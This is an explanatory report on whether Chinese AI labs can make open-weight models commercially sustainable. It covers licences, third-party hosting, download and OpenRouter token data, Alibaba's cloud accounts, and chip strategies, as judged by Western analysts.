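# Western analysts on whether Chinese labs can make money from open-weight AI models

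## What do Chinese labs give away, and who is judging whether it pays?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it and adapt it. Most of the leading Chinese AI companies release strong models this way, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Training a strong model is expensive, and investors, newsletter writers, academics and bank analysts outside China have been arguing about how a company can earn back the cost of a model it gives away. The argument dates from January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

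### What a release contains

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and they then hold most of what it has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. To release a model openly, a lab posts its weights on a site such as Hugging Face, usually with a description of the model's design and the code needed to run it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), compared four Chinese model families and found weights, design and code available for all of them. Each developer had also published a technical report within three weeks of launch.

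Labs usually withhold their training data and training code, so outsiders can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. "We might not know what's in there," the Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Many researchers therefore reserve the term "open source" for releases that include the data and code as well as the weights. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) classes the American Olmo models as open source and the main Chinese families, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, as open-weight. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and traces the practice of releasing weights back to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model.

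The missing data matters less to the business question than it does to scientists, because another company can sell the model's answers with the weights alone. The lab keeps the means of making the next model.

The licence determines whether that other company owes the lab anything. MIT and Apache 2.0, two standard software licences, are called permissive because they let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model, provided they keep the licence notice. Apache 2.0 also includes a patent grant, which protects users from lawsuits over patented techniques inside the model. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen under Apache 2.0. An American cloud company can therefore load DeepSeek's weights onto its own chips, charge customers for each token (the small unit of text in which the industry counts and prices model use) and pay DeepSeek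 nothing. Companies that do this are called third-party hosts.

Chinese labs made their licences more permissive in 2025, but some have since added conditions. In 2024, Meinhardt and colleagues note, Alibaba restricted some Qwen2.5 models to research, and DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. Both companies chose permissive licences for their main releases of 2025. Moonshot now asks companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million revenue threshold, and MiniMax has a similar requirement for its M3 model at $20 million a year. Z.ai requires a security review from companies above $10 billion before they use GLM-5.3. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert's co-host Florian Brand described the change as "two steps backwards" from the openness that followed R1. These custom terms are not open-source licences,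 and courts have yet to test many of them.

### The companies

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have large businesses besides AI models. Alibaba runs online shops and China's leading cloud service, and its Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models in the world. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. Baidu runs a search engine, and its chief executive was one of China's loudest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. For companies like these, a free model can be a complement, meaning a product people use alongside one they pay for, such as cloud computing.

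A company with other income may still keep its models closed. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its most advanced models early in 2026, then said in July that it would publish those of Qwen3.8 Max. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson suspects that the reversal had something to do with a speech Xi Jinping gave in favour of openness the week before. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the large exception among Chinese labs because it keeps its best models closed, though it has released some open-weight ones.

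DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax mainly build models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models and began at Tsinghua University in Beijing. MiniMax sells models under its own name and, like Z.ai, is publicly traded. These four have far fewer resources than large technology companies such as Alibaba. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues put Alibaba's market value at about $380 billion, against valuations of roughly $4 billion for Moonshot and $5.6 billion for Z.ai. The two groups are not fully separate, though, because Alibaba and Tencent have invested in both Moonshot and Z.ai.

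A specialist lab that publishes its weights can still sell subscriptions and access through an API, a paid connection that lets a customer's software send questions to a model on the lab's computers. Many customers prefer this to running the model themselves. "Most people don’t want to deal with installing, updating and debugging" open software, the investor Kevin Xu said in *China’s AI firms scaled up on open source models* (2026). Demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so high that, three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, the company ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company draw on "all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. The model then reaches far more people than Moonshot could serve alone. Under a permissive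 licence, however, customers who use a third-party host pay the host rather than the lab.

### Why a model differs from open-source software

Some companies have become rich by giving software away. The usual example is Red Hat, an American company that distributed a version of the free operating system Linux and was bought by IBM for $34 billion in 2019. Bill Gurley, whose venture capital firm Benchmark was an early investor in Red Hat, describes the approach in P3 Institute's *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy* (2026) as finding a need, starting an open project and, if it catches on, building a company that sells service, support and extra features around it.

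The recipe relies on two things that an AI lab lacks. First, copying software costs almost nothing and customers ran Linux on machines they already had, so each new user added little to anyone's bills. Second, outsiders did much of the work. Gurley's list of open source's strengths starts with shared development, in which many people write and test the code. People who download an open-weight model adapt it and publish their own versions, and labs can learn from these, but each lab still pays for its next training run alone.

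Thompson's essay deals with the first of these differences. A company that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of research and development but still has to pay for inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, though many people, he writes, think of such models as free. Research and development is a fixed cost, so a company that spends $1 million on it spends the same amount whether its revenue is $100,000 or $100 million. Inference uses computing power every time, so its cost grows with sales. If it takes 50 cents of computing to produce the tokens that bring in $1, a company with $100,000 of revenue spends $50,000 on inference, and a company with $100 million spends $50 million.

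He then asks what happens if buyers stop caring whose model gives them a correct answer. In that case AI becomes a commodity, like copper, and sellers compete on cost. In his example, suppliers A, B and C can each make ten units, at $10, $15 and $20 a unit respectively, and buyers want 25 units at $20. All three sell at $20, so A earns $10 a unit, B earns $5, and C earns nothing. C cannot raise its price to recover what it spent on research or borrowed for equipment, and eventually goes bankrupt.

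Thompson's example is about rival models, but it fits rival hosts of one open-weight model even better, because they sell nearly the same thing. The lab that trained the model is one of several hosts, and the only one with training costs to recover. Unless it can run the model more cheaply than the others, or customers have a reason to prefer the original maker, it ends up in nearly the same position as supplier C. Red Hat never had to compete on who could run computers most cheaply. A closer precedent may be Amazon's cloud business, which Gurley discusses in the same essay. Amazon built it largely on open-source components that no supplier could charge it for, and Gurley concludes that "the operator wins, not the IP owner".

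Stratechery's argument applies only once supply has caught up with demand, and in July 2026 it had not. Chips were scarce, and sellers could charge well above their costs. Lambert wrote in November that hosts of open-weight models, also short of chips, were still barely competing on margins. So the commodity example describes where the market could go once computing power is plentiful, and a lab may earn good money until then.

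List prices are a poor guide to which labs have lower costs. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi reportedly uses many more tokens per answer, which could cancel out its lower price. Thompson also doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to serve. He thinks they look cheap because American labs can't meet demand and so charge high prices.

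### What "commercially sustainable" can mean

Analysts disagree partly because they use one phrase for three different conditions. The easiest to meet is that a lab serves its customers at a profit. The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which is 50 percent in Thompson's example. A much harder condition is that the remaining revenue also covers research, staff and the training of new models. If the company with $100 million of revenue and $50 million of serving costs spent another $80 million on these, it would lose $30 million a year despite serving its customers at a profit.

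Someone has to supply the $30 million. A company can also be sustainable because investors, a parent company or a government will fund it until it covers its own costs, which depends as much on their patience as on the company's accounts. DeepSeek is the clearest example. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after a visit to China's main AI conference, describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Its valuation rests on its status as a national champion and the expectation that the state will underwrite it. Alibaba can similarly fund Qwen from its other profits. An analyst who praises a lab's margins and one who doubts that it will ever recover its training costs may therefore both be right.

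### Who is judging

Kevin Xu writes Interconnected, a newsletter in English and Chinese on technology, business and geopolitics. According to ChinaFile, he worked in the White House and the Commerce Department under President Obama and was a senior executive at GitHub, the site where programmers share code. His job at GitHub gave him direct experience of open source as a business. He also runs a hedge fund, Interconnected Capital, which invests in the "picks and shovels" of AI, so his clients' returns depend on some of the trends he writes about.

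Nathan Lambert's newsletter has a confusingly similar name, Interconnects. He trains open models himself, and worked on Olmo at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, until June 2026, as he recounts in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. By November he was executive director of Trillium Labs, and he gave a talk at Cornell in that role, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026). Few Western commentators know the technical side as well. He also campaigns for American investment in open models through his ATOM Project, which cites Chinese competition as a reason, so he has some stake in the Chinese labs looking formidable. He has disclosed advisory agreements with two American AI companies, Arcee AI and Mercor, according to Pulse Augur's *AI Analyst Nathan Lambert Reframes Blog for Open Science Mission*, a machine-written summary of his own post.

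Xu and Lambert wrote an essay together in June 2026 against banning open-source AI, which Lambert includes in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026). Their agreement that open models are worth having is therefore closer to one opinion than two.

Jordan Schneider edits ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, technology and American policy. He usually focuses on what Chinese developments mean for the United States. Much of his material comes from interviews, so ChinaTalk publishes other people's judgements as well as his own. In *Why it sucks to work in AI in China*, he and Xu, one of his guests, discuss the shortage of computing power and the weak Chinese market for business software.

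Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese articles about AI in his newsletter ChinAI and adds his own comments, so English-speaking readers can follow what Chinese journalists and engineers say to each other about these companies. In his academic work, he argues that countries gain more from spreading a technology through the economy than from inventing it first, so he tends to look at who uses a model and for what.

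Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish ratings and profit forecasts on listed companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Z.ai and MiniMax. They read the accounts more closely than anyone else discussed here, and later results can prove their forecasts wrong. But their employers may also want to manage share sales for the companies they rate, so there is reason to be cautious about their optimism in particular.

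## Does worldwide use of Chinese models bring their makers revenue?

Chinese open-weight models lead American ones on most public measures of use, but their makers seem to receive only a small part of what customers spend on the models. Those measures come mainly from two websites, neither of which measures a lab's sales. Hugging Face counts downloads, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models through one connection, counts tokens.

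### Downloads and derivative models

A derivative is a model made by adapting, compressing or further training a published one. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face in March 2026, the most of any model family. A newer count from the data firm MacroMicro is above 160,000, 2.6 times the number for Meta's models, and about 200 more appear every day.

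*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on language models, tracking about 1,500 of the main ones. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads to the American models' 723 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

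A broader study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), found a much narrower Chinese lead. It used Hugging Face's internal records on 851,000 models of every kind, including those that make images and speech. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers 15.8 percent. More than half of downloads were of models from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of whom repackage models that others have trained.

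The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported the same study with 44.2 percent of downloads for China and 27.9 percent for the United States. These figures probably reflect a different rule for crediting adapted copies. Unaffiliated individuals have 13.9 percent of downloads in The Decoder's version instead of 33.8 percent, as expected if a stranger's compressed copy of Qwen counted as a Qwen download. China leads under both rules, but its share depends heavily on which rule is used.

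Automated traffic inflates all these counts. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, and many requests come from software that repeatedly fetches the same small model. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests keep downloading a tiny model that hardly anyone uses. To limit the problem, they counted one download per user per day and left out older models. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from later months, so their recent totals may include more of this traffic.

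Compressed copies cause a similar problem for counts of derivatives. People often shrink a model to fit on a laptop, then upload the result as a new model. Lambert and Brand exclude the common formats for these copies, along with any derivative that has five or fewer downloads. Headline totals like 100,000 or 160,000 may well include many of them.

Downloads of small models are less likely to bring in revenue than downloads of large ones. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of the downloads in the ATOM data. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Models this small can run on a laptop or a single chip, so their users often have no reason to pay anyone for access. Customers are more likely to rent the largest models. Among those above 250 billion weights,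 DeepSeek leads with 47 percent of downloads.

Lambert and Brand also compare models of similar size and age. They divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class the same number of days after release. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 7.4 after 90 days, and DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. The Chinese lead is therefore less consistent among large models than in the overall totals.

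Download counts can also greatly understate use. A cloud company may download DeepSeek's weights once, keep a copy and serve thousands of customers from it. That download may be worth more commercially than a million others. Hugging Face also doesn't publish where downloaders are, as Lambert told an Interconnects reader who asked how many were American. He still considers downloads one of the best measures available. They are good evidence of which models developers choose to build on, but only very weakly indicate what anyone earns.

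### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures track spending more closely, because its customers pay for most of the tokens they use. But press reports often confuse a share of all its tokens with a share of the tokens used by the most popular models.

Chinese open models accounted for 1.2 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 and reached nearly 30 percent in 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. ARY News reported these numbers under the headline *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, but they cover only one marketplace. Lambert and Brand give a much higher share, 72.7 percent in January 2026, up from 2.8 percent 14 months earlier. Their figure covers only the ten most used open models each month, so it excludes Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's closed models.

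By October 2026, Chinese models accounted for at least half of all the tokens. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article for the state-run Global Times, put the total for 5 to 11 October at 172 trillion, with 86.7 trillion for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. These figures give a Chinese share of 50 percent. Comparing only the two national figures gives 82 percent, but that leaves out the 66 trillion tokens included in neither. The national figures seem to cover only the highest-ranked models, since the top five, all Chinese, account for 81.8 trillion of the 86.7 trillion. The true Chinese share is therefore probably somewhat above 50 percent. It includes any Chinese model, whether or not its maker has published the weights.

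Use of Chinese models has grown very fast. In early August it was 34 trillion tokens a week, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026).

This may be a poor guide to the wider market. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because the site has a limited range of users and models, and its figures lean towards models that lack an API elsewhere. A bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in them, for example. The site is also small. The head of China's National Data Administration said that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a bulletin from a Bank of Finland research institute. At that rate, they would process OpenRouter's total for the October week in about 30 hours.

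A token can also bring in very little money. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash was the second most used model that week, with 12.2 trillion tokens. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) gives the model's price as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, customers would have paid between $1.8 million (if every token were input) and $6.1 million (if every token were output). The same number of Kimi K3 tokens would cost 20 to 30 times as much. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5 percent of what customers spend, and its income per token has fallen about 60 percent as customers move to cheaper models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

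### Use by American companies

The most repeated figure on American use is 80 percent, and people usually misquote it. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told The Economist that a start-up that had chosen open models had an 80 percent chance of using a Chinese one. This was his impression, not a survey result. The essay *American AI is locked down and proprietary* applies the figure to all start-ups. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* keeps the restriction to open models but presents the remark as research on developers worldwide. The restriction matters because if a quarter of start-ups used open models, 80 percent of those would be only 20 percent of all start-ups.

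Lambert argued in 2025 that people underestimated how many companies could not use Chinese models because of their origin, even if the companies ran the weights on their own computers and sent no data to China.

That barrier looks weaker in 2026, at least among technology companies. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. eWeek reports that DoorDash also uses Chinese models, and that such models account for 60 percent of American businesses' tokens on OpenRouter. The usual explanation is price. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said that use of open-weight models had surged because the leading closed ones were "too expensive". Lindy AI, a start-up that makes AI assistants, said it had cut its inference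 costs by 90 percent by moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's.

These are mostly software companies, which can change models easily. Data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, covers a wider range of firms. Fortune reported that 6.1 percent of those that spend money on AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January. The platforms also offer American and European models, so the share that pays for a Chinese one is probably smaller. But the figure leaves out firms that run the weights themselves or reach them through a general cloud account. Lambert's point probably still holds for many companies, though it no longer describes the ones that use the most tokens on OpenRouter.

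Even where American companies have adopted Chinese models, the makers may receive nothing, because permissive licences require no payment.

### What happens when other companies host the model

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, studied how Chinese labs earn money. Zhang (张) summarised the results for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Six leading Chinese companies together had about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the study concerns how a lab's sales change once other companies can offer the same model, and its clearest example is GLM-5.3-Flash.

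Z.ai put the model on OpenRouter on 26 August 2026 at half price and published the weights at the same time. Other hosts began to offer it within hours. Twelve were offering it a day later and 26 by 15 September, and eight of the 26 charged less than Z.ai. In those 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 percent to 22 percent, while total use of the model rose 17 percent.

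The growth did little to make up for Z.ai's lost share. Suppose customers used 100 tokens a day at the start, 88 of them from Z.ai. By the end they used 117, of which Z.ai supplied 22 percent, or about 26. Its volume had therefore fallen by about 70 percent, while the other hosts' volume had risen from 12 tokens to 91. With a 22 percent share, Z.ai would have needed total use to quadruple to keep its original volume. If it had the same share in the October week described above, its part of customers' spending on OpenRouter would have been between $0.4 million and $1.3 million.

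One case supports only limited conclusions. Z.ai's share was bound to be high before other hosts had loaded the weights. Its launch discount ended on 9 September, according to the model's page in OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026), so the doubling of its price may explain some of the loss of share. Customers on OpenRouter can also change hosts with very little effort, unlike companies with Z.ai contracts or programmers who pay for its subscription. And if Z.ai had kept the weights to itself, fewer people might have tried the model.

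DeepSeek went through something similar in 2025, over a longer period. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* found that use of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models on other companies' computers grew nearly twentyfold after R1's release, while the share of tokens that DeepSeek served itself fell every month. Price cannot be the whole reason, because DeepSeek was already very cheap. SemiAnalysis points to the trade-offs in serving a model. For example, a host that processes many customers' requests together spends less on each token but makes everyone wait longer, and some customers will pay more for speed. In the GLM-5.3-Flash case, too, 18 of the 26 rival hosts charged at least as much as Z.ai.

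Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. Zhang's summary does not explain the method. Such an estimate requires the number of tokens each host serves and the prices it charges, but many hosts publish neither their volumes nor their discounts for large customers.

DeepSeek's revenue allows a rough check of the 8 percent figure. Epoch AI puts that revenue at about $1 billion a year, and Rhodium Group, another research firm, at $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). If DeepSeek receives 8 percent of what customers spend on its models, they spend between $6 billion and $12 billion a year, nearly all of it with other companies. That is not absurd given how many tokens China uses, but the range shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is safer to conclude only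 that DeepSeek receives a small part of the spending.

Kyle Chan is therefore right that labs can keep selling access after others host their models, but his point doesn't establish how much they will sell. A lab that receives 8 percent of the spending on its model earns more by publishing the weights only if total spending is more than 12 times what it could have earned by keeping them closed. That may be realistic for a little-known lab, since many foreign customers would never have sent their data to its servers. It seems much less likely for a lab that already has many paying customers. Moonshot and Z.ai are trying to recover some of the hosts' income, Moonshot through its licence for Kimi K3 and Z.ai through revenue-sharing deals with cloud companies.

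A lab's own app is better protected because a rival host cannot take over its users, but most of those users pay nothing. Zhang reports that MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom 1.77 million, or about 6 percent, paid. ChatGPT's rate is similar, at about 5 percent, but its standard subscription starts at $20 a month, while Z.ai charges 79 yuan, or about $11. Asia Society likewise found that labs struggle to earn money from inference inside China, except for video generation, which consumers and businesses pay for.

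Widespread use may help a lab in ways that bring in no money at first. Luong describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. But when a customer uses a third-party host, the host has records of what the customer asked and where the model failed, so the lab misses some of the most useful feedback.

### Diffusion as a different measure of success

Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it first. In one of his historical cases, the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy, largely because so many of its industries adopted machine tools. His argument suggests also judging AI models by how many factories, hospitals and offices put them to good use. A cheap model that dozens of companies can host has an advantage by that measure.

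GLM-5.3-Flash did well by this standard in the same three weeks that Z.ai lost most of its volume. Competition from 26 additional suppliers, some of them cheaper, hurt Z.ai but helped bring the model to more users.

Ding's theory is about national power, not whether an AI lab can make a profit. The articles he translates in ChinAI often discuss the prospects of Chinese AI companies, but the judgements in them are their Chinese authors'.

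Diffusion of this kind also doesn't obviously favour China. When Airbnb uses Qwen to handle customer service more cheaply, an American company benefits. In Ding's view, use inside China matters more. A count of 140 trillion tokens a day suggests there is a lot of it, but doesn't show whether it has made anyone's work more productive. If it has, the Chinese government might reasonably fund labs that never recover their training costs. Z.ai's shareholders would still need the company to make money or the government to keep funding it.

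## Can cloud services, chips and licence fees pay for free models?

A company that loses model sales to other hosts can still profit if it sells something else that the model's users need. Alibaba sells cloud computing and designs its own chips, so it may earn back the cost of Qwen through those businesses. Moonshot has no such business and is trying to charge the companies that host its models.

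### Giving away one product to sell another

In 2002, the programmer Joel Spolsky used the theory behind Alibaba's approach to explain why large companies were paying teams of engineers to write free software. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products’ complements," he wrote in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V*. Flights to Miami are a complement to hotel rooms there, because cheaper flights bring more visitors who need somewhere to stay. Hotel owners therefore want seats to be a commodity, with many airlines competing on price, because that is when flights are cheapest.

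Microsoft is his best example. It licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to sell it to other computer makers. Those companies copied IBM's machine and competed on price, so more people bought computers, and nearly every computer needed a copy of Microsoft's system.

The strategy worked because Microsoft had no serious competitor in the product it charged for. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the same pattern, explicitly states that a company needs to dominate one layer of a product while it encourages competition in another. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but that software did badly and Netscape's new owner dropped it. Sun Microsystems made its money from hardware but promoted free software and Java, a system that let programs run on anyone's hardware. Spolsky thought this left Sun with nothing it could charge a good price for.

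Whether a cloud company recovers the cost of a free model can depend on its share of the hosting. In an invented example, a company spends $100 million on a model and publishes the weights, and customers spend an extra $1 billion on computing to run it. Every host keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, so the company breaks even if it hosts half of the extra use. With 60 percent, it earns $120 million and is $20 million ahead. With 30 percent, it earns $60 million and is $40 million behind, while its rivals make $140 million from a model they didn't pay for.

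Suppose customers would have spent half of that $1 billion anyway, running some other free model. The company's own model then caused only $500 million of new spending, and the company would have to host all of it to break even.

### Is Qwen the reason Alibaba's cloud is growing?

Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53 percent from a year earlier to 61 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, Chen (陈) reported in *阿里最新财报* (2026). Revenue from outside customers rose 64 percent. AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, or 49 percent of recurring revenue from outside customers, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026).

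But much of this has little to do with Qwen. Alibaba attributes part of the growth to AI labs that rent its computers to train and run their own models. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* points out that Alibaba's platform for model access, Model Studio, sells GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models alongside Qwen. Customers who buy tokens there pay for computing, storage and network access as well as the model. Alibaba would earn most of that money whichever model they chose.

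Revenue from model access would come closest to measuring Qwen's sales, although it would include other labs' models. Alibaba (2026) called model access a new engine of cloud growth in its results for December 2025. In his opening remarks on the November call, chief executive Eddie Wu listed model access with computing, storage and AI applications as a source of growth, but gave no separate figure.

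Qwen could still attract customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A company that has adapted Qwen may expect Alibaba to run it best, and may then buy databases and storage from Alibaba too. This effect is hard to see while chips are scarce, and Wu expects demand for computing to exceed supply for several years. If Alibaba can already rent out nearly all its capacity, extra demand for Qwen may let it charge more but can't add many sales. Open release also can't explain all the recent growth, because Alibaba kept its most advanced models closed for part of 2026.

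Bank analysts have praised Alibaba's quarter without settling whether cloud services can pay for free models. UBS called cloud growth strong and noted that the group's adjusted operating profit was 16 percent above expectations, according to 中金在线's *瑞银：阿里巴巴-W(09988)云业务增长强劲 经调整EBITA胜预期* (2026). That profit rose by about 24 billion yuan from a year earlier. Online shopping, where Alibaba had cut its losses on fast delivery, improved by 27.5 billion yuan, more than the group's entire increase.

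Alibaba has listed the results of its Qwen lab and apps separately from those of its cloud business since the June quarter (*2026年六月底止季度业绩公告*, 2026). Rao (饶) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026) that the cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, while the lab and apps lost 10.5 billion. Their combined loss was about 1.7 billion yuan, down from around 8 billion the previous quarter. A year earlier, the two together had roughly broken even.

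At the cloud business's profit margin of 14.5 percent, Qwen would have to generate 72 billion yuan of cloud revenue a quarter to cover that 10.5 billion yuan, more than the cloud's entire revenue. Using the average margin is a harsh test, because new sales have been more profitable. Over the past year cloud revenue grew by about 21 billion yuan and profit by 4.8 billion, a margin of 23 percent. At that rate Qwen would have to generate about 46 billion yuan a quarter, still two and a half times Alibaba's revenue from all AI-related products.

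Alibaba's cloud profits don't yet cover what it spends on its models and apps, and its shopping business covers the rest. Part of the loss comes from the rising running costs of the Qwen app, which Alibaba would bear even if it had never published any weights, so these figures don't show that open release is a mistake.

### How long can the large companies keep paying?

Alibaba's shopping business made an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan in the quarter, which could cover the lab's losses several times over. Data centres are a much bigger expense. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* found that free cash flow (the cash a company has left after running costs and investment) at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from a combined 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

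The earlier figure covers twelve months and the later one six, so a fairer starting point is the average for half of 2025, about 85 billion yuan. From there, the drop is about 100 billion yuan. Tencent's AI-related prepayments, which came to 51 billion yuan in a single quarter, could explain roughly half of it.

Rhodium found much the same in the United States, where the free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Some of those companies sell access to closed models, so giving models away can't be the main cause. Companies are building data centres faster than their revenue grows, whether their models are open or closed. Falling cash flow matters for Chinese labs because it leaves their parent companies and investors with less money to lose on models.

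Alibaba has since spent more. Its free cash flow was minus 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and minus 34.5 billion in the September quarter, and Rao reports that Wu doesn't expect it to turn positive until the second half of 2028. The company sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. The advertising fees and commissions it collects from merchants fell 5 percent in the September quarter, but would have risen 1 percent without a change in how it accounts for subsidies, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

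Wu still aims for $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, at a margin above 20 percent. The lab's present losses would be small by comparison. But after the United States announced new chip export controls on 16 November, he said the cloud business's growth target for next year might drop to between 30 and 45 percent, and Alibaba might build less computing capacity than planned.

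### Free models as marketing abroad

Kevin Xu's argument applies even to labs that don't own a cloud business. In *Chinese Open Source: A Definitive History*, published in Interconnected in March 2026, he describes open release mainly as a way to find customers abroad. Growth in China is slow, and many foreign buyers are wary of anything Chinese. Free weights let a developer in Berlin or San Francisco try a model without signing a contract or trusting a Chinese company with any data. Xu accepts that the lab gives up some early revenue, but thinks the reputation it gains is worth more.

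The lab then makes money from hosted services. Xu's example is OpenClaw, a free program for building AI agents that became hugely popular in early 2026 but was difficult to install. Moonshot and MiniMax were among the first companies to offer a version they ran on their own computers. He compares this with Amazon's cloud business and with MongoDB, which gives away its database software and sells a hosted version.

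OpenClaw is an odd example for a lab that wants to give away its own models, because neither Moonshot nor MiniMax had made it. They were earning money from something others had developed, as the companies that host Kimi and GLM now do. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu soon offered hosted versions as well. Xu gives no revenue figures for any of these services.

His argument about reputation is more convincing. Few foreign programmers had heard of Moonshot before it published its weights, and advertising would probably not have persuaded many to try it. But a reputation brings in money only if customers buy from the lab, and Z.ai soon lost most of its GLM-5.3-Flash business on OpenRouter to other hosts. The benefit also shrinks as a lab becomes famous. By the time Moonshot ran short of capacity for Kimi K3, it needed chips more than free publicity.

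### Who earns money when a free model sells chips?

Engineers usually write AI software for Nvidia's chips first. A model may run slowly on another company's chips, or not at all, until someone rewrites the parts that do the heaviest calculations. A popular free model that already runs well on Huawei's chips gives buyers a reason to choose those chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, so companies can run it without Nvidia's.

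Huawei receives the money from those chip sales, so DeepSeek benefits only if Huawei gives it something in return, such as a discount, help from its engineers or an early place in the queue for new chips. An early place could be very valuable to a lab that is short of computing power. But any such deal would be a private bargain, and Huawei would have less reason to offer one once other labs had tuned their models for its chips too.

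A free model also does not protect any one chip maker for long. Spolsky observed that software can easily make hardware interchangeable, since a little extra code lets the same program run on different machines. Because V4's weights are public, engineers at any chip company can adapt the model to their own chips. This helps Huawei take customers from Nvidia, but it could later help a cheaper Chinese rival take them from Huawei.

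Alibaba can keep more of the benefit because it owns its chip designer, T-Head. The company says it is training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips and that Model Studio already uses domestic chips to answer customers' requests. T-Head's next processor, the V900, should have three times the computing power of the current one and enter mass production in early 2027. Wu argues that designing chips and models together will keep lowering the cost of computing. If he is right, Alibaba could run Qwen more cheaply than rival hosts and profit even when they all charge the same price.

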